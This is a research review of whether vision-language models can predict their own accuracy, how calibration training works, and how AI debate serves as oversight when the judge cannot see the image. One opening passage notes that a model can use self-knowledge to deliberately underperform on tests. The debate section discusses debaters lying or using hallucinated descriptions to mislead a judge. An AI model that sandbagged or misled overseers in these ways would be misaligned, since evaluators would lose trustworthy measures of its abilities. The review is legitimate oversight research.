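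Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that safe delegation requires trust that matches the worker's true capabilities. An AI system that can either do a job or delegate it also needs to judge its own capabilities accurately. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that this self-knowledge also has dangerous uses. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test has to predict which questions it could solve, or it will miss its target score. All the text models they tested overestimated their success on coding tasks, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

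### Predictions made before answering

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 27 open VLMs, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and six proprietary ones. They sorted 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks into 13 kinds of task, such as counting, reading text and finding a small object in a large photograph. Before a model answered any of the questions, a prompt named one kind of task, defined it in a sentence and showed two example questions with their images. The model then predicted what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right.

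Kim and Moon scored the predictions on 11 of the 13 kinds, because the questions for the other two didn't rank the models reliably. They also left out one open model that often ignored the required answer format. Of the remaining 26 models, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the open models predicted 84% accuracy but reached 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

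A model can predict its average score accurately and still misjudge which tasks it will do worst on. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score on finding small objects in large images, where it scored 94%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes a text model that chose to answer about as many questions as it could solve, but its choice of whether to answer was wrong for 21% of the questions.

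Kim and Moon therefore compared seven kinds of task in pairs, checking whether the one with the lower predicted accuracy also had the lower actual accuracy. They gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in actual accuracy. The open models' predictions gave the right order for 52% of the pairs, close to chance. The average accuracy of the other open models gave the right order for 94%, and no open model's own predictions did as well. When Kim and Moon asked a model directly which of two kinds it would do better on, it chose correctly only 42% of the time.

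The table shows part of the results for GLM-4.6V-Flash, which they chose as a typical open model.

| Kind of task | Other models' average | Accuracy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which object is closer | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| Reading text | 72% | 81% | 98% |
| Finding small objects | 66% | 76% | 82% |
| College-level questions | 58% | 57% | 88% |
| Maths with figures | 57% | 52% | 82% |

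The example questions probably misled the models. One of the two college-level examples asked which letter in a picture represents oxygen, and one of the two maths examples asked what time a clock showed. Both make a hard kind of task look easy. With four other sets of examples, the models were right on 58–68% of the pairs, so 52% is the lowest of five results. All five are far below 94%, but that figure shows how predictable the order is from thousands of marked answers. The models never saw those answers, so they shouldn't necessarily be expected to reach 94%.

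The models also had some general knowledge that they didn't apply to themselves. When Kim and Moon asked how "a typical vision-language model" would do, in 59% of pairs the models identified the kind of task they themselves did worse on.

### Blurred images and crowded scenes

Kim and Moon next tested whether the model could predict how its accuracy would change as images got worse. They showed it three example questions with images at one level of damage and asked it to predict its accuracy on 100 such questions. They then compared the predicted drop in accuracy from the first level with the actual drop. For counting, they raised the number of objects from 1–3 to 21–50 instead of damaging the image.

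| Change | Open models tested | Predicted too large a drop | Predicted almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Covering part of the image | 25 | 18 | 1 |
| Lower resolution | 27 | 17 | 3 |
| Noise | 25 | 13 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| More objects | 27 | 0 | 22 |

Every open model underestimated how much harder counting gets with more objects. A crowded photograph can be sharp, so its quality doesn't indicate that counting will be difficult. Many models predicted that their accuracy would fall to zero on blurred or covered images, although guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right.

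In Fauzan and Surya's experiment, by contrast, fog hardly lowered the stated confidence of three of these 25 models. Yet 24 of the 25, including at least two of those three, predicted that they would do at least 10 points worse on blurred images. Fog and blur are different kinds of damage, but a model may well predict that a set of images will be hard without lowering its confidence when it answers.

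For nearly every open model, the average drop of the other models was a better estimate of the model's drop than its own prediction. Across blur, compression, covering and noise, the open models' predictions were 15 points further off than that average, compared with only 2 points for GPT-6.1 Terra and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Removing the difficulty that all models share

A model may correctly predict that it will do badly at maths only because maths is hard for every model. In Kim and Moon's results, the kind of task explained 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy, and each model's overall accuracy explained 36%. The remaining 20% came from individual models' strengths and weaknesses on particular kinds of task. These typically shifted accuracy by about 6.5 points, and chance could explain only a small part of that.

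Studies of text models also found that predictions of a model's success rely mostly on difficulty that models share. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve various questions. In six of seven comparisons, the combined judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgements did. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that agreement between models can make self-knowledge hard to detect. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own internal vectors or from another model's. On questions where the two models' results differed, probes using the model's own vectors had an advantage of about 5% for facts but none for mathematics.

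To isolate what is particular to a model, Kim and Moon used a partial correlation, which measures how far two things vary together once the influence of a third is removed. Suppose a model has these invented results, in per cent:

| Kind of task | Other models' average | Accuracy | Distance from line | Prediction | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with figures | 50 | 52 | +2 | 81 | +1 |
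| Reading charts | 60 | 54 | −6 | 80 | −2 |
| Counting | 70 | 76 | +6 | 84 | 0 |
| Naming colours | 80 | 78 | −2 | 88 | +2 |
| Judging depth | 90 | 90 | 0 | 87 | −1 |

The first step is to fit a straight line that predicts the model's accuracy from the other models' average. In this example, the line predicts an accuracy equal to that average. It predicts 60 on charts, but the model scores 54, which is 6 points lower than expected from the other models' results.

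The second step does the same for the predictions, where the best line is 70 + 0.2 × average. For charts, the line gives 82, and the model predicted 80, 2 points lower.

The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances. Their products add up to 2 + 12 + 0 − 4 + 0 = 10, and their squares add up to 80 and 10, so:

partial correlation = 10 / √(80 × 10) = 0.35

The ordinary correlation between prediction and accuracy in this table is 0.90, but most of it reflects difficulty that all the models share. The partial correlation is 0.35. It does not depend on the overall level of the predictions, so adding 10 points to every prediction would leave it unchanged. A model that predicted the same accuracy for every kind of task, or followed the other models' average, would score zero on this measure.

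There is little sign that the models could predict their particular weaknesses. The partial correlation for their real predictions averaged +0.12 over the 26 open models, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28, and only 14 models scored above zero. As a control, Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves, and the correlation fell to −0.01. With the four other sets of example questions, the correlation for the models' own predictions was only +0.02 to +0.05.

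### Five answers without marks

Once the models started answering, their answer probabilities provided more information. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind without telling it whether it was right. They averaged its answer probability over the five and calculated the partial correlation with this average in place of the prediction.

| Signal | Open models, average | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
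|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before answering | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 | +0.78 | +0.49 |

With five questions, the interval for the open models runs from +0.18 to +0.34, and 23 of the 26 models scored above zero. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions scored −0.01, so the signal doesn't just reflect how hard the questions were. The confidence the models stated right after answering scored only +0.13.

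The advantage is less consistent for individual models, with answer probability on five questions beating the stated prediction in 17 of the 26. Answer probability is also too weak a signal to help an overseer much. Kim and Moon simulated handing questions to a helper that is always right, starting with the kind of task that a signal ranked lowest. They scaled the benefit so that a random order scores 0 and the model's true order of difficulty scores 1. The open models' stated predictions scored 0.02, answer probability on five questions per kind of task scored 0.11, and the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

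People can turn confidence in single answers into a judgement about a whole task. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, had people alternate between two tasks in which they judged which of two boxes held more dots. At the end, participants chose the task they thought they had done better on. When one task was easier, they chose it more often, by 31 percentage points with feedback and 28 without. However, the easier task was easier for everyone, so this result doesn't show that people know their own particular weaknesses.

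Kim and Moon trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to predict its accuracy from five of its own ungraded answers. Its predictions didn't reflect its particular weaknesses across kinds of task. They did partly reflect how it responded to damaged images, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to infer about as much from the same answers.

### Learning from marked answers

An overseer could also show a model how it did in the past. Kim and Moon added 2, 5 or 15 earlier questions of the same kind to the prompt, with the model's answers and, in one version, marks showing which were right. The table gives the average error of the predictions in percentage points. The error was 22.0 without any earlier questions.

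| Questions in the record | Prediction, with marks | Prediction, without marks | Accuracy in the record used as the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 16.3 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 18.8 | 8.7 |

Given 15 marked answers, the models would have predicted more accurately by copying the share that were correct. When Kim and Moon showed a model another model's record as its own, its prediction moved 5.4 points toward that record for every 10 points of difference between the two records.

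Barkan and colleagues found a similar limit in text models that accepted or declined a series of coding jobs and saw the results. After failures, some models accepted fewer jobs and earned more, but most became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do.

### Training on past accuracy

To find out whether a model could learn to predict its weaknesses on kinds of task it had not tried, Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own past accuracy. They divided the questions into 31 narrower kinds and added 109 combinations of task and image condition, such as a level of blur. They tested each model only on kinds left out of its training.

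They also trained each model on the accuracy of another model with different strengths. If training gives a model knowledge of itself, it should learn more from its own results than from another model's. The table gives overestimates in percentage points. Its last three columns show how often a model correctly picked which of two unfamiliar kinds of image it would do better on.

| Model | Overestimate, untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another's | Pairs right, untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another's |
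|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.6 | +2.3 | −7.5 | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +14.8 | +0.2 | +7.6 | 50% | 68% | 52% |

Training on their own results removed most of the models' overestimation, but they still couldn't reliably tell which unfamiliar kinds of images would be hard for them. The other models' average accuracy identified the harder kind in 94–96% of the same pairs. No model had a reliably higher partial correlation after training on its own results than after training on another model's.

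Even the improvement in a model's overall estimate of its accuracy may not reflect self-knowledge. After training on Gemma-4-31B's results, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own accuracy by 2.3 points, the same as after training on its own results. A model can apparently improve its predictions by learning a typical accuracy figure from any model of similar accuracy.

Training the three models on their own results raised their average score in the hand-off simulation from 0.10 to 0.59. More than 80% of this gain came from GLM-4.6V-Flash, which started at −0.48. Training on another model's results raised the average to 0.49.

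Training text models to predict their accuracy on single questions also has limits. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found that trained models predicted their accuracy well on questions similar to the training questions, but on less similar ones their predictions mostly followed how consistently they chose one answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that a trained text agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at a given task would fail.

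For now, an overseer does better to rely on test results than to ask the model. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 text models on tasks with parts that required skills they had earlier scored poorly on. When the models could decide whether to attempt these parts, they attempted and failed 60% of them. A separate program that used the earlier scores to restrict what the models could attempt cut this to 14%, while showing the models their scores made no significant difference. Part of the reduction is automatic, because work that a model hands over can't count as its failure.

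### How far the results reach

Each of Kim and Moon's kinds of task is a group of benchmark questions that may not measure a single skill. For three of the 11 scored kinds, which models were relatively strong after adjusting for overall ability depended on the benchmark, and a fourth kind had only one benchmark. An apparent weakness in reasoning about charts may therefore be a weakness on one particular set of questions. On the seven more consistent kinds, answer probability over all questions still had a partial correlation of +0.31 (interval +0.15 to +0.47).

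A correlation over 11 data points is very imprecise for any one model. GLM-4.6V-Flash's stated predictions scored +0.33, but a standard approximation gives a range from about −0.4 to +0.8. The averages over 26 models are more precise, although their intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of models, not from the choice of tasks. The models aren't independent either, since 12 of the 27 belong to the Qwen family.

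The main results come from models with reasoning turned off or, for some proprietary models, set to its lowest level. Kim and Moon repeated the tests on two open models with reasoning on. The average error in predicting their own accuracy across image conditions fell from 32 to 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B and from 37 to 29 for Gemma-4-31B. The share of task pairs ordered correctly rose from 21% to 56% for Qwen and from 64% to 78% for Gemma. But when asked directly which of two kinds of images they would do better on, Qwen was right only 41% of the time and Gemma 51%.

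## Can training make stated confidence follow what the model saw?

Training can make a small VLM's stated confidence much better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. There is less evidence that the improvement comes from tracking how well the model saw each image. Models trained to predict their accuracy on each kind of task had mostly learned a typical score. Training on single answers provides far more feedback, because every question with a known answer provides a check on the model's confidence.

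### Why models have little reason to report doubt

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions with known solutions, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model can't make out the object in a foggy photograph and has four options to choose from. A guess scores 0.25 on average and "I can't tell" scores 0, so training favours guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model gives it with 95% confidence or 30%. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) adds that nothing in this reward connects confidence to image quality.

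### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

A proper scoring rule scores a stated probability in such a way that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Most of the work on training confidence uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is p, then:

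expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. For the foggy photograph, p is 0.25. The expected loss is 0.19 if the model reports 25%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.68 if it reports 95%.

Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome matters because a loss based on the absolute difference would train the model to exaggerate its confidence. Under that loss, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by reporting 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%.

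The Brier score has a loophole when it is the only reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore adds the score to the usual reward for correctness, in a method called RLCR:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. Some other proper scoring rules can still favor a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. With a logarithmic score, that answer would earn 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

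A model can improve its Brier score without getting any better at recognising its errors. Suppose it is right on 90% of clear images and 50% of blurred ones, sees equal numbers of each, and always reports 95% confidence. Its expected Brier score is 0.27. Reporting 70% every time lowers the score to 0.21, and reporting 90% for clear images and 50% for blurred ones lowers it to 0.17. About 60% of the total reduction can be achieved by reporting a lower constant confidence, which has no type-2 sensitivity.

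### Low confidence has to appear in training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model produces. A model that almost always reports confidence above 90 rarely produces a 30 for the scoring rule to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of text models, addresses this by first training the model on examples that cover the full range of confidence levels.

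Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, ran into a similar problem with a different kind of training. He had a text model, Gemma 3 4B, answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers set the confidence target for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He then trained the model to give its most common answer with that target. Following his preregistered plan, he used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

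On new questions, training lowered the type-2 AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.51 and the model's accuracy by almost 8 points. The plan had excluded 893 questions, most of which had a confidence target of 5%. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to report high confidence whatever the question.

When Cacioli put the excluded questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50, so the gain came from pairing each question with its own target. He made this change after seeing the first result, so the new result needs replication. The model's type-2 sensitivity had improved, but it reported either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%, so both levels were too extreme by about 18 points. Its accuracy again fell by almost 8 points,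 so teaching it wrong answers can't be the main reason for the drop.

For a VLM, the equivalent mistake would be to train only on images the model reads correctly.

### Training on clear and damaged images

In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions about images. They paired each image with a copy that had noise over the parts most relevant to the question. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and for having higher confidence on the original than on the noisy copy. It also rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized confidence in wrong ones.

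Du and colleagues calculated confidence from the token probabilities over the whole response, not from confidence the model stated, so their measure is related to answer probability. The table shows their results on a set of mathematics problems with figures.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original images | 23.0% | 26.4% |
| ECE, original images | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| ECE, noisy images | 0.66 | 0.64 |
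| Type-2 AUROC, original images | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Type-2 AUROC, noisy images | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Drop in confidence caused by noise | 0.32 | 1.39 |

The last row uses the study's own confidence scale. In the study's examples, 15.2 is low and 17.3 is high. After training, noise lowered the model's confidence about four times as much as before. But its confidence was no better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones on noisy images, and only slightly better on the original images.

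Better accuracy can explain the small gain in calibration. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the original images was its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to about 88% before training and 89% after.

The design of the reward makes these results less surprising. The model was rewarded for a gap in confidence whether or not the noise had made its answer worse, so it could earn that reward just by recognising noise. The reward for confidence in right answers isn't a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is (2p − 1) times the confidence, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating the highest possible confidence whenever p is above 50%.

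Du and colleagues report a much larger gain in accuracy, to 42%, for a full system that also samples several answers and consults Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure is weak evidence of how well the trained model knows its own perception.

Cui and colleagues applied a similar idea to stated confidence, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Each model answered every question eight times with the clean image and eight times with a damaged one. It lost reward when its confidence in a right answer was less than 5 points above its confidence in a wrong answer to the same question. It also lost reward when its confidence on the damaged image was too close to its confidence on the clean one, and the required gap grew with the damage.

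On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the penalty for damaged images substantially reduced calibration error while accuracy stayed about the same, so better accuracy can't explain the improvement. The penalty for ranking a wrong answer too high mainly raised accuracy. This second penalty is the most direct attempt among these methods to train type-2 sensitivity, because it compares right and wrong answers to the same question about the same image. However, Cui and colleagues measured accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, none of which isolates type-2 sensitivity.

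The required gap in confidence also applies when the damage is too slight to affect the answer. The earlier *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained VLMs to match their stated confidence to how strongly key objects in an image had been disturbed. Both methods tie confidence to the damage rather than to the resulting loss of accuracy.

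### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

VL-Calibration, the method of Xiao and colleagues, trains a model to describe the image, reason about it and answer, and then to give one confidence score for what it saw and another for its reasoning. The confidence in the answer is the harmonic mean of the two:

confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

This stays close to the lower score. With 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning, it gives 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.60.

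The reward for the combined confidence is based on the Brier score, as in RLCR. The score for seeing needs a separate target, but the training data don't record whether the model saw each image correctly. Xiao and colleagues estimated this from the token probabilities of the model's description. They measured how far these probabilities shifted when 80% of the image was hidden, and how widely they were spread. They counted a description as reliable if the shift was large, meaning the description depended strongly on the image, and the spread was small.

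This target is imperfect. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 descriptions, and the estimate separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.75. A model with high confidence in a misreading can also satisfy both conditions, since its wrong description may depend heavily on the image.

They trained on 12,000 questions and tested on 13 benchmarks. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-VL-4B.

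| Training | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, one score | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| RLCR, two scores | 70.1% | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Two scores and a target for seeing | 71.5% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.10 |

When an answer is wrong, the full method also puts a heavier penalty on words in the description that the image only weakly supported. Asking the model for two scores made no difference unless perception had its own training target.

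Accuracy, calibration and type-2 sensitivity all improved. Better accuracy probably explains part of the rise in AUROC from 0.52 to 0.69, but it explains little of the further rise to 0.76. For an ideal observer on a two-choice task, going from 70.4% to 72.7% accuracy would add only about 0.02 to AUROC.

The results are even clearer on CLEVR, a benchmark that depends mainly on vision. Accuracy hardly changed with training (92.0% before and 93.5% after), but the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.80. The ECE rose slightly, from 0.025 to 0.035. This is almost purely a gain in type-2 sensitivity, although with accuracy this high, there are few errors from which to measure it.

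Xiao and colleagues also labelled 1,000 responses by hand and found that the trained model's score for seeing was substantially lower when it had misread the image. The untrained model gave high scores whether or not it had misread the image.

*SAVOR* (2026) works at a finer level, training a model to rate its confidence in each claim that someone could check against the image, such as a count or a colour. When confidence is low, the model zooms in on part of the image before it answers or declines.

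### Methods that leave the model unchanged

Researchers can also combine the signals a model already provides. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven VLMs on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.86–0.91 compared with 0.46–0.78. But on the university-level questions of MMMU-Pro, stated confidence was the better signal for at least four of the five open models.

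Dang and colleagues fed a small statistical model both signals, the agreement between them, the gap between the two most probable options and the spread of the option probabilities. They fitted this model on questions with known answers. Finally, they shifted all the scores up or down so that their average matched the accuracy.

This worked well for calibration and poorly for type-2 sensitivity. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, ECE fell from 0.42 for the better of the two signals to 0.02, but AUROC also fell, from 0.70 to 0.60. Across the five open models and six tests, AUROC rose about as often as it fell compared with the better single signal. Dang and colleagues describe the method as mainly a recalibration tool. Accuracy stays the same because the VLM's answers don't change.

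The correction also relies on new questions being similar to those used to fit it. A simpler correction that Ferdous fitted to clear photographs made calibration worse on dark ones.

Xuan and colleagues tested the two-stage prompt, which has a model rate its description of the image before answering and requires neither training nor access to probabilities. They compared it with self-reflection, in which the model answers first and rates its confidence in a second turn. The last column again estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE.

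| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, single prompt | 47.7% | 0.47 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, self-reflection | 47.7% | 0.44 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image first | 49.2% | 0.42 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, single prompt | 53.7% | 0.43 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, self-reflection | 52.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, image first | 57.0% | 0.37 | 94% |

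Both two-turn prompts lowered confidence by about the same amount. Describing the image first worked better because the models gave more correct answers, so there is no sign that rating the description made their confidence in what they saw more realistic. Xuan and colleagues didn't report an AUROC for these prompts.

### Does trained confidence depend on what the model wrote?

Of these methods, VL-Calibration has the best evidence of improved type-2 sensitivity. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that, after this training, models' stated confidence has little connection to the description and reasoning that come before it. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL models before and after the training.

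In one test, they replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version and left the rest unchanged. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows how often the difference was at most 0.1 for the 4B model on four sets of mathematics problems.

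| Part replaced | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Confidence was therefore often insensitive to the text before training, and training didn't fix this. It is less certain that training made it worse, because the trained model gives two scores and Yang and colleagues averaged the changes in both. If a new description changed only the score for seeing, as it ideally would, averaging would halve the change and more cases would fall below 0.1. The increase for descriptions was also much smaller in the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

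A second test checked whether confidence fell when the model was shown an error. A larger model wrote a correct description and correct reasoning for each problem. Yang and colleagues then introduced one error, such as a false number in the description, an arithmetic mistake or a wrong final answer. On average, the error lowered the 4B model's confidence by 5.9 points before training and 5.3 after, and the 8B model's by 8.4 points before and 6.5 after. Errors in the description had the least effect.

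A small drop is partly reasonable when the error is in the description or the reasoning, because the final answer was still right. But a perception score should fall clearly when the description contains a false number.

Yang and colleagues also hid all of the model's own text from it before asking for its confidence. Before training, the 4B model's average confidence was 4.3 points higher with the text than without it, and after training it was 1.2 points lower with the text. They interpret a difference near zero as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning, but a perfectly calibrated model would also show no difference. Suppose such a model is right 70% of the time. Without its reasoning, it should report 70% for every answer. With its reasoning, it might report 90% for half the answers and 50% for the rest, and the average would still be 70%. Comparing the type-2 AUROC with and without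 the text would be a better test.

The models' own expressions of doubt had little systematic effect on their confidence either. The trained 4B model used phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its responses, but its confidence did not generally fall after them. Yang and colleagues measured confidence again at the end of the next sentence, by which time the model may sometimes have resolved its doubt.

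These results matter because VL-Calibration had lowered the 4B model's average ECE from 0.43 to 0.12 and raised its AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76 on the ten benchmarks in the study. A model could achieve gains like these just by learning which questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. If it reports 95% confidence on every easy question and 45% on every hard one, its ECE is zero and its type-2 AUROC is 0.80.

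*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) argues that training text models on stated confidence scores improves how they report confidence but may leave their underlying uncertainty unchanged. These models can state different confidence levels for the same answer to the same question. The paper proposes dropping the stated score and instead rewarding agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones.

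Yang and colleagues' tests don't show that trained confidence ignores the image, because the model had the image as input throughout. It might base its confidence directly on the image and rely little on its own description. Their evidence also comes from small models, mostly on mathematics problems, where much of the difficulty is in the reasoning.

Xiao and colleagues' test with missing figures shows more directly whether confidence depends on the image, because the questions stayed the same. VL-Calibration's average confidence was 0.83 with the figures and 0.22 without them, compared with 0.94 and 0.53 for RLCR. VL-Calibration's confidence therefore can't depend on the question alone. But a missing figure is much easier to notice than a misread number in a figure that looks clear.

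## What happens when debate and other oversight rely on these reports?

Some proposals for supervising AI systems give the overseer only a model's description of an image, so the overseer can't catch a misread number by looking. One of them is debate, in which models argue for rival answers before a judge who knows or sees less than they do. If the judge can't see the image, every argument depends on what the debaters say they saw, and their confidence is one of the few clues the judge has about who saw it correctly.

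### From revealed pixels to descriptions

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents state their answers, take turns making short statements, and try to convince a judge. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

The first test of debate used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The table shows how often the judge sided with the true digit, compared with its accuracy on randomly chosen pixels.

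| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped a lot when the liar had to commit to one digit in advance. But the honest debater already knew the right digit, so the experiment did not test errors of perception. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them. Irving and colleagues stress that the evidence shown to the judge must be impossible to fake. For example, two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

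They also built a game for people, in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel per game. If one player says that a spot is the cat's green eye, the other might reply that it is a blade of grass. The first can then point out that grass would continue above and below the spot, and can reveal a pixel there if the other player denies it. The players argue mostly in words, but one who lies about a colour risks being exposed by a revealed pixel. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult.

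The digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* also compares it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer. The judge saw four of the 36 squares of each picture. A judge trained only on random squares reached the right answer more often with debate than with consultancy, by 5 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. When the judge was instead trained on the debates or consultancies themselves and knew which digit the model claimed, its accuracy on handwritten digits was 94.4% with consultancy and 94.1% with the best form of debate. That judge had learned mostly to believe the claim, which was safe enough because the squares it saw were real and its training penalized it for believing false claims.

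### A judge who gets only words

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) also withheld the images from the judge, a text-only reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The debaters were four open VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each. The questions came from three image benchmarks: MME (yes-or-no questions about perception and everyday reasoning), MMMU (university-level questions) and MathVista (mathematics problems). Whenever two VLMs gave different answers, each described the image and defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge read the descriptions and arguments and chose an answer. In the consultancy version, the judge questioned one VLM for two rounds.

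The table gives accuracy on the questions where a model disagreed with one of the others, which is why the figures in the first column are so low.

| Model | Alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

When two models disagree on a question with several options, at most one of them is right. The first column averages about 42%, so one of the two debaters was right in roughly 84% of the debates. The judge was right in about 59%, so it picked the right debater roughly 70% of the time when one of them was right, which is well above chance given that it never saw an image. The gain over the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, is much smaller. Always siding with that model would have made the judge right in 55%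 of the model's debates, compared with 60.5% after hearing the arguments.

Debate also made it harder for a model to win with a wrong answer. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, models' win rates were roughly in line with their accuracy.

It is less clear that the judge could detect perceptual errors. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model can find a mistake in a calculation without seeing the image, and many of the questions required reasoning. To catch a misreading of the image, the judge had to notice that a claim was implausible or conflicted with the debater's own description. Its instructions also told it to give detailed claims more credit, but a model can describe in great detail something that isn't there. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can mislead the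 judge. The debaters gave no confidence ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether ratings would have helped.

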